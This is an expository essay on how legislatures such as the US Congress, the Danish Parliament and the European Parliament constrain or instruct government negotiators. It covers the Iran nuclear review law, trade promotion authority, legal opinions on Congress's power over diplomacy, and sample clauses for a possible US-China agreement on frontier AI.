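In early 2015 the United States and five other powers were close to an agreement with Iran that would limit its nuclear programme in exchange for sanctions relief. Obama intended to make it a political commitment. On 9 March, 47 of the 54 Republican senators told Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke "with the stroke of a pen" an agreement that Congress had not approved.

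The senators told Iran that the president's promise was worth little, but they did not demand any particular terms. Martin expected almost the opposite effect from involving a legislature early. Iran's foreign minister dismissed the letter as propaganda, and the negotiators agreed on the outline of a deal less than a month later. Nobody can tell whether Iran asked for more because of the letter.

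Many Democrats disliked the letter but also wanted Congress to review the deal. In April, the Foreign Relations Committee approved a compromise bill 19–0 after removing a requirement that the president certify that Iran was not supporting terrorism against Americans. Obama then dropped his veto threat. The Senate voted 57–39 against an amendment to treat the deal as a treaty, then passed the bill 98–1, with only Tom Cotton, who had organised the letter, voting against it. The House passed it 400–25, and the *Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015* became law on 22 May.

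The law requires the president to send Congress any nuclear agreement with Iran within five days. Congress normally has 30 days to review it. The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Congressional Action in Relation to a Nuclear Agreement with Iran* explains that Congress had 60 days if the agreement arrived between 10 July and 7 September 2015, apparently to allow for the August recess. During the review, the president may not give Iran further relief from sanctions Congress has imposed by law. If Congress enacts a resolution of disapproval, he may not provide that relief under the agreement at all.

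This gave Congress control over only part of the deal. Congress could not stop Obama from concluding the agreement or prevent the European Union and the United Nations from lifting their own sanctions. But without relief from American sanctions, Iran would have had little reason to comply.

A disapproval resolution was also hard to enact, because it needed 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, a majority in each house to pass, and two-thirds of each house to override a veto. Members of Congress have since proposed a similar review for exports of advanced AI chips.

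The negotiators finished on 14 July, four days into the period that triggered the longer review. The UN Security Council endorsed the deal on 20 July, the day after Congress received it, but it would not take effect for another 90 days, which left Congress time to act. On 10 September all 54 Republican senators and four Democrats voted to end debate on disapproval. They were two votes short, and two further attempts failed, so Obama did not need to use his veto. Some senators proposed *SRES 251*, a resolution claiming that the review law did not apply because Obama had not sent Congress the whole agreement. The Senate did not adopt it.

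The law also required the president to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying and that the sanctions relief was justified. Trump refused to certify this in October 2017, which gave Congress 60 days to restore the sanctions through a fast procedure that opponents could not filibuster. Republicans controlled both houses, and most of them had opposed the deal, but they let the 60 days pass without restoring the sanctions. Trump withdrew from the deal on his own authority on 8 May 2018 and restored them himself.

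The senators' letter had therefore correctly predicted what a later president could do. But Obama could not have made the deal more durable by sending it to the Senate as a treaty, because approval would have taken up to 67 votes and only 42 senators had opposed ending the debate. The alternative to a revocable deal was probably no deal. While Iran complied, it kept no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. By November 2026 it had 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 percent, a short step from weapons grade, according to International Atomic Energy Agency figures reported in Boston 25 News' *Iran is reviewing proposals focusing on Tehran’s nuclear program, officials say*.

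### Congress and the Iran talks of 2025 and 2026

Republicans in Congress did set terms for the talks with Iran that Trump opened in April 2025. In May, 52 of the 53 Republican senators and 177 House Republicans wrote to him that Iran must give up all capacity to enrich uranium. His envoy, Steve Witkoff, had said in April that Iran could continue low-level enrichment, but he reversed himself the next day and had called enrichment a red line before the letter appeared. The letter therefore supported a position the administration had already adopted, though it may have made that position harder to abandon. In early June, news reports described an American proposal that would have allowed some enrichment for a time, but Trump publicly ruled that out. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, before the next round of talks, and the United States joined nine days later.

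The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. In June the American and Iranian governments signed a memorandum of understanding meant to stop the fighting and reopen the Strait of Hormuz to ships. It allowed 60 days for talks on Iran's nuclear programme and on sanctions. Members of Congress now argued mainly about whether they would get a vote.

Republican leaders were coming to see the memorandum as only an agreement to negotiate, which would put it outside the 2015 law, according to Jewish Insider's *Some senators say Iran deal can skip Congress* (2026). Tim Kaine, a Democrat who had helped write the law, thought the answer depended on whether the memorandum contained any nuclear commitments. Officials then read the draft to journalists. Under its terms, Iran would at a minimum have to dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions without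 permanently ending them, as Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reported. By Kaine's test, those terms made a good case for review. The law covers agreements "relating to" Iran's nuclear programme, whatever form they take, so calling the document a memorandum did not settle whether the law applied.

There was more agreement that a final deal would have to come before Congress, as members of both parties told Semafor for *Republicans and Democrats unite*. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who supported the 2015 law as a senator, had promised a House committee on 3 June that the administration would comply with it, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. Trump also said he was willing to send the interim deal for review, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers in the dark on Iran deal* (2026).

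Some senators wanted a larger role than the law gave them. Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican, thought a final agreement should go to the Senate as a treaty. Mike Rounds of South Dakota said Congress would have to vote if the administration wanted "something other than a political agreement", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Congress must review Iran agreement, senators say*.

The truce soon collapsed, and the two governments reached no final agreement. In the November elections Democrats won control of both houses from January 2027, which would make it easier to pass a resolution of disapproval but not to override a veto. Both houses had also passed a measure to limit the fighting, but the administration treated it as non-binding, and the Senate rejected another by 51–48 in November, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax, citing Reuters. By December, Trump was expressing doubt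 about the talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026).

### The bargain in trade law

Congress has had more influence over trade agreements, because most of them require changes to tariffs and other American laws. In 1974, after its refusal to carry out the customs promise made in the Kennedy Round, Congress created a procedure that let it set aims for trade talks and promised other governments a vote on the text they had signed. The latest version, the Trade Promotion Authority law of June 2015, passed the Senate by 60–38 and the House by 218–208. Its objectives covered subjects from farm exports and patents to labour standards and currency. The main steps were as follows:

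- The president notified Congress at least 90 days before talks began. During the talks, negotiators consulted the trade committees and gave members access to the drafts.
- He notified Congress again at least 90 days before signing and published the text at least 60 days before signing.
- After signing, he told Congress which laws would have to change, and an independent commission estimated the economic effects.
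- Once he submitted a bill to carry out the agreement, both houses had to vote within 90 days in session. They could not amend it, and a simple majority in each house was enough.

The ban on amendments helped American negotiators because other governments could make their best offers without worrying that Congress would accept their concessions and rewrite the rest.

Courts did not enforce the objectives. If a president missed them, Congress could reject the agreement or withdraw the promise of a timed vote. In April 2008, under an earlier version of the law, the House voted 224–195 to suspend the timetable for an agreement with Colombia that President George W. Bush had submitted over the objections of Democratic leaders. Congress did not approve the agreement until October 2011.

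The United States and 11 other countries signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership in February 2016, but Obama never submitted it to Congress for a vote. Orrin Hatch, who chaired the Senate Finance Committee and had sponsored the 2015 law, objected that the agreement gave too little protection to biologic medicines, which are made from living cells. American law shielded their makers' test data from competitors for 12 years, and one of the 2015 law's objectives was to get similar protection abroad. The negotiators had obtained eight years, or five with other measures. Both main presidential candidates also opposed the agreement, and Trump withdrew from it in January 2017. The other 11 countries went ahead but suspended 22 provisions, many of which the United States had requested.

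Trump's replacement for the North American Free Trade Agreement offered ten years of protection for these medicines. By the time he could submit it, Democrats had won the House, and they wanted that protection removed and the labour rules strengthened. The Speaker held back the vote until Mexico and Canada accepted these changes in December 2019. The House then approved the agreement by 385–41 and the Senate by 89–10. The House had been able to change the text despite the ban on amendments because the president needed its leaders' cooperation. The objectives set by one Congress also did not reliably predict what the next would approve.

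The authority lapsed on 1 July 2021, and President Biden did not ask Congress to renew it. His administration pursued trade agreements that did not change tariffs, including one with Taiwan in June 2023. Congress responded with a law that approved this agreement and required negotiators to share drafts of any later one. Biden signed the law but said he would treat those requirements as non-binding where they intruded on his power to negotiate.

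In 2025 Trump made a series of trade deals without Congress by offering to reduce tariffs he had just imposed. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law he had used to impose many of them did not authorize tariffs. Other governments had already made concessions to escape those tariffs, although he could still try to impose tariffs under other laws.

### How long agreements last

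A president who avoids Congress can conclude agreements that could not win 67 votes in the Senate, or even a majority, but fewer people in Washington then have a reason to defend them. Legislators who have voted for an agreement have to explain a change of mind, and if a new law was passed to carry it out, fully undoing the agreement usually takes another law. Trump faced neither obstacle when he left the Paris Agreement and the Iran deal.

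Foreign governments take this into account. When Biden tried to restore the Iran deal in 2021 and 2022, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave it again, which he could not give. In November 2026, Iran was still asking for assurances that the United States was serious, according to Pakistan Times' *Trump says Iran wants to end war*. A government that expects an agreement to last only one presidency will want the benefits early and prefer concessions it can reverse. A limited exchange is therefore easier to negotiate than a permanent change.

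The best-known statistical study, Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, found that treaties lasted longer than comparable agreements that rested on a law. It applied survival analysis to 7,966 American agreements concluded between 1982 and 2012, counting an agreement as ended when it disappeared from the government's annual list of treaties in force. Nyarko concluded that a treaty is a stronger promise and that presidents would lose something useful by giving up treaties altogether.

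Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objected that Nyarko had not accounted for how long the governments meant each agreement to last. Many executive agreements have a fixed term because conditions are likely to change. For example, the United States concluded four agreements with Taiwan on farm exports between 1957 and 1967, adjusting the goods and quantities each time. In Nyarko's data, such a series would look like repeated failure, although the cooperation continued. Koremenos examined 76 agreements involving the United States, from a random sample of 234 worldwide. The executive agreements were much more likely than the treaties to deal with uncertain conditions and to have a fixed term.

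She also disputed the idea that longer commitments are more serious. Under the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, governments accepted export quotas for a limited period and later renegotiated them. She argued that the agreement demanded more of the United States than some human rights treaties that have no end date but are too vague to require much change in behaviour.

Her objection weakens Nyarko's conclusion but does not show that the two kinds of agreement are equally durable. Another difficulty is that presidents choose which agreements to send to the Senate. If they send those with broad support, these may last longer because of that support rather than the vote. Senate approval does not prevent withdrawal. George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Trump left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty on surveillance flights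 in 2020, all without asking the Senate.

The comparison is also of little use for judging the Iran deal, because Nyarko studied binding agreements and the deal was not binding. He mainly compared treaties with agreements based on a law, which have more support in Congress than agreements a president makes alone. Even that support does not guarantee compliance. In 2025 Trump imposed new tariffs on Mexico and Canada while the trade agreement that Congress had approved by large majorities was still in force.

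## How far Congress may lawfully direct a negotiation

Presidents of both parties have long held that Congress may decide what happens to an agreement but may not direct the person negotiating it. President Biden raised the same objection when he treated parts of the 2023 law on trade with Taiwan as non-binding. Congress has never fully accepted this view, and the Supreme Court has ruled on only part of the question.

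### The president's case

The Constitution does not mention negotiation. It lets the president make treaties and appoint ambassadors with the Senate's consent, and receive foreign ambassadors. Presidents infer from these powers, and from their general executive power, that they alone speak for the country abroad. As secretary of state in 1790, Thomas Jefferson likewise advised George Washington that business with foreign nations was "Executive altogether", except for what the Constitution specifically gave to the Senate.

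Senators sometimes favored leaving negotiations to the president. In 1816 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee opposed a resolution that would merely have recommended certain negotiations with Britain. It reported that the president was the best judge of when, how and on what subjects to negotiate, and that Senate interference would make him less accountable for the result.

The precedent presidents favour most is *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936). Congress had authorized President Franklin Roosevelt to ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war, and prosecutors charged the company with selling machine guns to Bolivia. The company argued that Congress had given the president too much of its power. The Supreme Court disagreed, and Justice George Sutherland went on to write that the president alone negotiates, that the Senate may not intrude, and that Congress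 as a whole is "powerless to invade" the field of negotiation.

In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court sided with the president against an act of Congress. A 2002 law let American citizens born in Jerusalem have "Israel" listed as their birthplace in their passports. The State Department refused to list it because the United States did not then recognise any country's sovereignty over the city. The Court ruled that only the president can recognise foreign governments and their territory, and that Congress could not make him contradict himself in an official document. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in dissent that the Court had never before accepted a president's direct defiance of an act of Congress in foreign affairs. The majority also remarked that the president has the sole power to negotiate treaties, though the case did not concern a negotiation.

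Presidents usually assert this power in signing statements, the comments they issue when they sign a bill. Ronald Reagan claimed exclusive authority over the "time, scope, and objectives" of negotiations in 1987, and Bill Clinton made a similar claim when he signed a fisheries law in 1996. George W. Bush said in 2004 and 2005 that his administration would treat provisions directing its diplomacy as "advisory", which in practice changed "shall negotiate" to "should negotiate". Obama (2009), in *Statement on Signing the Omnibus Appropriations Act, 2009*, instead promised not to treat such provisions as limiting his ability to negotiate.

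A signing statement does not change the law, but it tells officials which parts of it the president will not enforce against them. Presidents rely on these statements because Congress often puts its instructions into large spending bills, and vetoing one could close much of the government.

### Congress's case

Congress has powers over foreign affairs. It regulates commerce with foreign nations, sets tariffs, decides how the government spends money, and passes the laws needed to carry out the powers of every branch, including the president's. Defenders of Congress's authority argue that instructing the president to seek a trade or technology agreement is an ordinary use of those powers. If Congress may ban the export of a chip, they see no obvious reason why it may not tell the president to seek a matching ban from another country.

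They also dispute the precedents. Roosevelt had acted with Congress's permission in 1934, so the Court in *Curtiss-Wright* did not need to decide what happens when a president defies a law. Sutherland took the description of the president as the "sole organ" of the nation in foreign relations from a speech John Marshall made in the House in 1800. The constitutional scholar Louis Fisher has pointed out that Marshall was defending President Adams for carrying out an existing treaty by handing over a fugitive, not claiming that presidents could ignore statutes.

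Courts usually decide conflicts between the president and Congress using a framework that Justice Robert Jackson proposed in 1952, in a case on President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. The president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has forbidden it. A president who defies a statute can win only if the Constitution gives him the power to act and denies that power to Congress.

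The *Zivotofsky* majority applied this test and kept its ruling narrow. The government, citing *Curtiss-Wright*, had asked it to recognise an exclusive presidential authority over diplomatic relations in general. The Court declined to accept what it called "unbounded power". It said that Sutherland's broad language in *Curtiss-Wright* had not been necessary to that decision, and that the executive is subject to the ordinary checks of Congress even in foreign affairs. The Court therefore left open whether Congress may order a negotiation, set its aims or exclude an official from it.

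Congress has clearer authority over how an agreement is carried out within the United States. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that the president could not by himself force a state court to comply with an international judgment, because no law had given the treaty obligation domestic effect. Congress can also override a treaty domestically by passing a later statute, as the Court confirmed in 1888.

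Members of Congress rarely claim that Congress should conduct negotiations itself, and the Justice Department concedes that the Senate may reject a treaty and that Congress may refuse to carry one out. The two sides disagree about laws that take effect while the president's representatives are still negotiating.

### Why courts seldom settle these disputes

A court can rule only if someone with a concrete injury sues. A law that forbids a diplomatic meeting, or a president's decision to hold one anyway, seldom causes such an injury. The Supreme Court held in 1997 that individual members of Congress generally cannot sue just because a law or an official's action has reduced Congress's power.

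Judges also avoid disputes they think the other two branches should resolve. When President Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. In 1979 the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding whether Carter had needed the Senate's approval. Four justices considered the question political, and a fifth thought it was too early to rule because Congress as a whole had not challenged the president.

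Menachem Zivotofsky could sue because the passport was his. His parents brought the case in 2003, when he was a baby, and the Court decided it when he was twelve. Few negotiations would stay open that long.

*Earth Island Institute v. Christopher* (1993) is probably the closest a court has come to ruling on a negotiating instruction. A statute told the secretary of state to start negotiations with foreign governments on protecting sea turtles, which drown in shrimp nets. Environmentalists sued to enforce it, but a federal appeals court in California held that Congress could not compel the secretary to negotiate. The same statute also used Congress's power over imports to ban shrimp from countries without comparable protection for turtles, which gave foreign governments a strong reason to want talks. A trade court later ordered the government to apply the ban worldwide, and several Asian governments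 then challenged it at the World Trade Organization.

When no court rules, each branch acts on its own lawyers' advice. The executive gets its advice from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions other departments treat as binding. Congress and the courts do not have to follow those opinions.

### The 2009 opinion on United Nations meetings

From fiscal year 2005, Congress used its spending laws to restrict American delegations to certain United Nations bodies. The 2009 version, section 7054, barred the State Department from using its operating funds to pay for a delegation to any specialised UN agency, body or commission chaired by a government that the secretary of state had designated a supporter of terrorism. Iran, one of those governments, chaired the joint executive board of the UN's development and population programmes. State Department officials had attended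 a session of the board in January 2009 and wanted to attend another that began on 26 May.

Lawyers at the Justice Department told the State Department on 1 June that it could disregard the restriction. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Legislation Prohibiting Spending for Delegations to U.N. Agencies* (2009) first rejects Bush's solution of treating the restriction as advisory. Congress had written that none of the funds "may be used", which the lawyers read as mandatory, so they had to decide whether the restriction was constitutional.

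The lawyers concluded that it was not, because the president chooses who represents him in diplomacy. The State Department had no other funds for such delegations, so the law effectively excluded the president's main diplomats from a whole class of meetings. The lawyers cited Jefferson, the 1816 Senate report and the fate of a similar 1913 law, still in force, which bars the president from accepting an invitation to an international conference without specific legal authority. Woodrow Wilson reportedly called the 1913 law "utterly futile", and a 1926 survey found no case of a president asking permission to attend a political or diplomatic conference.

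The lawyers accepted that Congress could refuse to fund an activity altogether, but they argued that it could not use a spending condition like this one to control a power it could not control directly. They relied mainly on a 1946 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on paying named federal employees. They treated section 7054 as separable, so the rest of the spending law remained valid.

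Most of the precedents in the opinion are statements by presidents and earlier opinions from the same office. The 1946 case protected individuals from punishment without trial and did not involve diplomacy. Of the court cases it cites, only the sea turtle case and the passage in *Curtiss-Wright* directly support the claim about negotiations. Six years after the opinion, the Supreme Court said that the *Curtiss-Wright* passage was not necessary to the decision in that case. The president's right to choose his own envoys is still the most persuasive part of the argument, because diplomacy is hard to conduct through people Congress has selected.

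The administration sent officials to the board's meetings, as the New York Times reported in an article quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy's *OLC Opinion in the News*. Congress responded mainly by repeating the restriction in later spending laws, which did not resolve the disagreement.

### The 2011 opinion on dealings with China

Two years later Congress restricted a single White House office, the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The office advises the president on science and coordinates the American side of scientific cooperation with China under a 1979 agreement. Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who chaired the House subcommittee that funded the office, wanted to end that cooperation.

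Section 1340(a) of the April 2011 spending law barred the science office and the space agency, NASA, from using their funds "to participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way with China" or with a Chinese-owned company. It also barred them from using those funds to develop or carry out a policy or contract for doing so. The only exception was for activities that a later law specifically authorized.

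The science office broke those terms within a month. On 6 May, its director, John Holdren, opened and closed a dialogue on innovation policy with China's science minister. The office hosted a dinner for Chinese officials two days later, and Holdren then took part in the two governments' annual economic and strategic talks. One aim was to persuade China to drop purchasing and patent policies that discriminated against American companies. The office put the total cost at about $3,500, including nine employees' time.

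The Office of Legal Counsel's *Prohibition of Spending for Engagement of OSTP with China* (2011) confirmed advice that the science office had already received. Its lawyers relied on the principles of the 2009 opinion and went through the activities one at a time:

- Holdren could co-chair the meetings, because the president decides what to discuss with China and whom to send.
- His staff could prepare papers, travel and hire interpreters, because a diplomat who cannot prepare cannot negotiate.
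- The office could support a group of outside experts who monitored whether the two countries were keeping their commitments, to the extent that the group's findings informed the talks.
- The office could pay for meals and small gifts out of money Congress had provided for such purposes.

The lawyers considered part of the clause valid. They accepted that Congress could stop work that was not diplomatic, such as a conference at which American businesses discussed how to meet energy efficiency targets agreed with China. In their view, Congress could therefore bar the office from spending money on carrying out an existing agreement, but not from evaluating that agreement to prepare for the next round of talks.

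Wolf asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, for its own opinion. GAO answered on 11 October 2011 that the science office had broken section 1340. It also found that the office had broken the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend more than Congress has made available, because no money was available for meetings with China. Armstrong (2011), in *Office of Science and Technology Policy*, told a House subcommittee that GAO had not considered whether the clause was constitutional because that was for the courts to decide. GAO applies a law as written until a court strikes it down, and it knew of no court that had reviewed the clause.

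The two opinions are therefore compatible. GAO found that the office had done what Congress prohibited, which the office did not deny. The Justice Department found that Congress could not prohibit most of what the office had done.

Wolf then asked the attorney general to hold Holdren "to full account", according to *Rep. Wolf Ups the Ante on OSTP's China Activities*. Knowing and wilful violations of the Antideficiency Act are crimes, but the attorney general would have had to prosecute Holdren for following the Justice Department's advice. GAO's *Antideficiency Act Reports* lists the science office's formal response of 31 October, which disputed the finding and reported no violation, amount or corrective action.

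Congress replied more effectively by cutting the office's budget for fiscal year 2012 by about a third. The Justice Department had assumed throughout that Congress had given the office money for its general work, and Congress was free to give it less.

Congress also renewed the China restriction, now usually called the Wolf Amendment, and has done so every year since. The later versions relax the restriction by letting the science office and NASA deal with China if they certify to Congress in advance that the activity carries no risk of transferring technology or information important to national or economic security. Later versions also require them to consult the FBI and to certify that the activity will not knowingly involve officials implicated in human rights abuses.

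The restriction has affected NASA much more than the White House. NASA has stayed out of joint missions with China and has used the certification procedure for narrow exchanges, such as sharing observations of China's 2019 landing on the far side of the Moon. NASA mostly builds and operates spacecraft, and Congress may restrict that kind of work even under the Justice Department's reasoning. As long as Congress keeps renewing the clause, it will also apply to science office staff who take part in talks with China on AI, and the president's lawyers will probably respond as they did in 2011.

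### What the president has to report

Reporting requirements cause less conflict, because they leave the president free to negotiate. The Case–Zablocki Act of 1972 followed a Senate investigation that uncovered secret military commitments to several countries, including Thailand and Laos. Senator Clifford Case and Representative Clement Zablocki wanted Congress at least to know what the country had promised. Their law required the executive to send Congress the text of an agreement within 60 days after it took effect. If publication would harm national security, the text went only to the two foreign affairs committees, under secrecy.

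The original law covered only binding agreements, so a president could avoid it by making a political commitment instead. A 2022 amendment, which took effect in September 2023, closed part of this gap. The State Department must now send Congress a monthly list of the agreements and significant non-binding arrangements the government has concluded, with the text of each and the legal authority for it. It must also publish most of the texts within 120 days after they take effect. A non-binding arrangement is covered if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on foreign policy, or if committee leaders request it. The law exempts defence and intelligence arrangements, which could matter for AI because the armed forces and intelligence agencies might handle the most sensitive parts of an agreement.

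Congress still learns of an agreement only after the negotiators have finished. The amendment does not entitle Congress to drafts, so legislators who want to influence the text must rely on briefings, leaks or a separate law.

Senator Dick Clark, an Iowa Democrat, wanted the Senate to do more than receive information about executive agreements. His Treaty Powers Resolution of 1976 would have let the Senate declare that an executive agreement was really a treaty and then refuse to consider funding for it until two-thirds of the senators had approved the agreement. The plan was legally clever because it changed only the Senate's own procedure, which the Constitution lets each chamber set, and gave the president no orders. Clark tried again in 1977, and the Foreign Relations Committee approved a version in 1978, but a weaker proposal by John Glenn of Ohio, based on consultation, soon replaced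 it. Senators may have been reluctant to restrict their own choices on agreements they had not yet seen.

### Five clauses compared

Suppose that Congress wants to influence an agreement with China on frontier AI. It could write any of these clauses into a law:

| Sample clause | Likely response of the president's lawyers | How firmly it would hold |
|---|---|---|
| "Congress urges the President to seek equal limits on training" | No objection | Creates no duty |
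| "The Secretary of State shall open negotiations on such limits within 90 days" | Treat it as advice | Weakly |
| "No funds may be used to negotiate or carry out an agreement without equal limits" | Disregard the part on negotiating | Weakly for talks, firmly for most domestic work |
| "The President shall send Congress the text within five days of signing" | Comply, perhaps with exceptions for secrets | Firmly |
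| "No limit on training shall have effect in US law until Congress approves it" | Accept it where the limit needs a law | Most firmly |

The urging clause is safe from legal challenge because it requires nothing of the president. The directing clause sounds much stronger but may achieve little more. A president who wants to negotiate would do so anyway, while one who doesn't can cite the sea turtle case or open the talks and let them fail. A court would struggle to judge whether he had tried hard enough. For a directing clause to matter, Congress needs to attach a consequence within its own powers, such as the import ban in the turtle law.

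The spending clause bars the use of funds both for talks with Chinese officials and for testing models under a resulting agreement. Under the reasoning of the 2011 opinion, the State Department could continue the talks despite the clause, but a federal laboratory could not spend money on the tests. A careful drafter would put the two prohibitions in separate sentences, so that the second remains in force if the first is invalid.

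Congress also uses spending bans to keep particular wording out of agreements. A provision printed in Congressional Record (2026) bars the use of funds to put any of three clauses from trade agreements with Singapore, Australia and Morocco into a new trade agreement. The clauses strengthen patent holders' power to block imports of goods sold abroad. The bill containing the ban became law on 23 January 2026, according to Bill Sponsor's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026). Under the Justice Department's view of negotiations, Congress probably cannot dictate wording in this way. But a president who needs Congress to pass a law for a trade agreement has little to gain by including wording that Congress has banned.

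The reporting clause would be lawful because Congress needs the information to legislate and presidents have accepted such duties since 1972. The 2015 law on Iran used the same five-day deadline. A demand for drafts during the talks would be more open to legal challenge, and Biden objected to such a demand in 2023. Presidents argue that foreign governments will not make tentative offers if they expect Congress to read them the next day.

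The approval clause is the firmest, but only where an agreement depends on domestic law, as a cap on training would. If Congress demanded a vote on an agreement that only promised to report AI accidents, a president would probably call that interference with diplomacy. Even for a cap, he might claim that an older statute on emergencies or defence production already gives him the authority, so Congress would have to bar the use of those statutes to impose a cap it has not yet voted on. That restriction would become law only if he signed it or two-thirds of both houses overrode his veto.

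## Parliaments that instruct or veto negotiators outside the United States

Danish ministers regularly clear their negotiating positions with parliament, which American presidents say Congress may not require of them. Before an important vote in the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states adopt EU laws, a Danish minister proposes a negotiating position to a parliamentary committee. If parties holding a majority of the seats object, the minister has to propose a different one.

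### How the Danish mandate works

In early 1973, a month after Denmark joined the European Economic Community, a minister returned from Brussels with an agreement on pork prices, and a majority of the parties in the Danish Parliament refused to accept it. The parliament's European committee responded with a report of 29 March 1973 that set out a system of negotiating mandates. It was the first such system in Europe, according to the Danish Parliament's *The European Affairs Committee*. Olesen, who represents the Danish Parliament at the EU, points out in *How to make parliamentary scrutiny more effective?* that governments in the Council commit their countries to apply what they agree there, so a parliament that waits for the result is too late to influence it.

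The government needs a mandate on EU matters "of major significance", but only has to inform the committee about matters of considerable importance. The government itself decides which category each matter belongs to.

The ministry sends written notes in advance. The minister then presents the position orally, usually on the Friday before the Council meets, and answers questions. Each party says whether it agrees, and the chair adds up the seats that the objecting parties hold in the whole parliament, without a formal vote in the committee. A single member can therefore speak for a party. The committee has 29 members, but Olesen reports that usually only one from each party attends.

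The Danish parliament has 179 seats, and a minister's negotiating position stands unless parties with at least 90 of them object (Jensen and Martinsen, 2012, *Out of Time?*). If parties with 80 seats support a position, parties with 85 oppose it and parties with 14 say nothing, the minister has a mandate even though more seats are against the position than for it. Danish governments take and hold office under the same rule. Rittelmeyer (2025), in *The Danish Parliament and EU affairs*, calls it "negative parliamentarism", because a government doesn't need majority support as long as no majority opposes it.

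Most Danish governments are minority governments. The far-left and far-right parties that keep them in office often oppose EU laws, so ministers need votes from other parties and often consult them before the committee meets. This preparation helps explain why the committee accepts about 90 to 95 percent of positions, a figure Jensen and Martinsen take from earlier research. The high rate could mean that the committee is weak or, equally, that ministers avoid proposing what it would refuse.

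A minister who needs more room to negotiate during the talks has to go back to the committee. Since 2006 the government may have to seek a new mandate if a proposal changes fundamentally. It can handle smaller changes without asking the committee, which leaves the minister some freedom to bargain.

The committee's meetings have mostly been public since 2006, and anyone can watch them online. A foreign diplomat can therefore check a minister's claim that the parliament will not accept a proposal, but can also learn how much the parliament would accept.

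### What Danish mandates achieve

Ministers sometimes want a mandate. *Parliamentary Scrutiny of EU Law Proposals in Denmark* (Finke and Melzer 2012) examines why the Danish parliament issued mandates on some EU proposals between 2006 and 2008 and left the government free on others. Ministers tended to ask for a mandate when most Danish parties were united against a hostile majority in the Council, which is when they should want one according to Schelling's argument. The other motives had more to do with distrust. When the government needed the votes of a party outside it, that party asked for a mandate if it feared that ministers would strike a deal with foreign governments at its expense. Coalition partners also used mandates to control each other's ministers.

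The evidence that mandates improve the results for Denmark is weak. The main problem is that they often come too late. The Council and the European Parliament adopt most EU laws jointly. Since 1999 they have been able to finish at the first reading, and by 2008–09 they did so for 80 percent of these laws. A few representatives of each institution work out the text in private, often before ministers have formally taken positions. When that happens, a mandate given on the Friday before ministers meet concerns a text they can hardly change.

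In 2006 the committee asked for earlier mandates, and the government agreed to try to present its position before the member states' ambassadors authorised the Council's negotiators to start. Jensen and Martinsen found that in practice the government seemed to come to the committee when the negotiators wanted authority to close the deal. Sometimes the government, like the committee, did not know how far the private talks had gone.

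The EU Reform Group, a group of experienced outsiders including a former foreign minister and a former European commissioner, later reviewed the system at the committee's request. Its report, *The Danish Parliament in Europe*, concluded from interviews that the parliament "exerts only minimal influence" on EU legislation. The group wanted the parliament's specialist committees to give a general mandate seven weeks after the Commission publishes a proposal, and the European committee to give a more specific one at about three months.

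In *Negotiations as Usual*, Johansson tested whether citing constraints at home helps negotiators. Negotiators in the Council's working groups rated how often their colleagues cited such constraints and how influential those colleagues were. Those who cited constraints more often were generally rated more influential, and the effect was much larger in groups where every country had a veto. But Johansson found no such effect for minority governments or for countries with the strongest parliaments, which included Denmark on one of the two indexes he used.

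One possible reason is that a minority government can look for a different majority at home, so other governments doubt that its parliament really limits what it can accept. Its minister may also be half-heartedly defending a position that the opposition imposed. Or a country whose parliament is known to be strict may not need to mention it. The study measured reputation rather than results, and negotiators who already had influence may have felt freer to bring up their parliaments. The finding about minority governments also changes if caretaker governments count as minority ones.

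The timing problem would be smaller in a treaty negotiation, because the talks last longer and the parliament still has to approve the result. But the Danish experience suggests that a mandate should come before the text takes shape, and that someone has to tell the legislature when the text changes. The US Senate set its terms for Kyoto early enough but had no procedure for being told about changes to the text.

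### Who instructs the European Union's negotiators

On many subjects the EU negotiates with other countries as a single party, under Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The European Commission, the EU's executive, recommends opening talks. The Council authorises the talks and may give the negotiator written directives. The Commission usually negotiates, consulting a committee of officials from the member states. When the text is ready, the Council decides whether to sign it and later whether to conclude it, which binds the EU.

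The Council also needs the European Parliament's consent before concluding most important agreements, including any on a subject where the Parliament shares the power to make law. The Parliament decides by a majority of the votes cast. It can approve or reject an agreement but, unlike the US Senate, cannot amend the text or attach reservations. Agreements that concern only foreign and security policy do not need its consent.

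The Council's directives bind the Commission more firmly than any resolution binds an American president. The Council is made up of ministers from the national governments, but it counts as a legislature because it passes EU laws together with the Parliament. The elected Parliament has no vote on the directives, and Article 218 only entitles it to be "immediately and fully informed" throughout. The Parliament gained a larger role by showing that it would use its veto.

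### Bank data and ACTA

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury secretly began to search records of international bank transfers held by SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries messages between banks. When SWIFT decided to move its European records out of the United States, the Treasury needed the EU's agreement to keep using them. The Council signed an interim agreement on 30 November 2009, the day before the Lisbon Treaty took effect and gave the Parliament its veto over such agreements.

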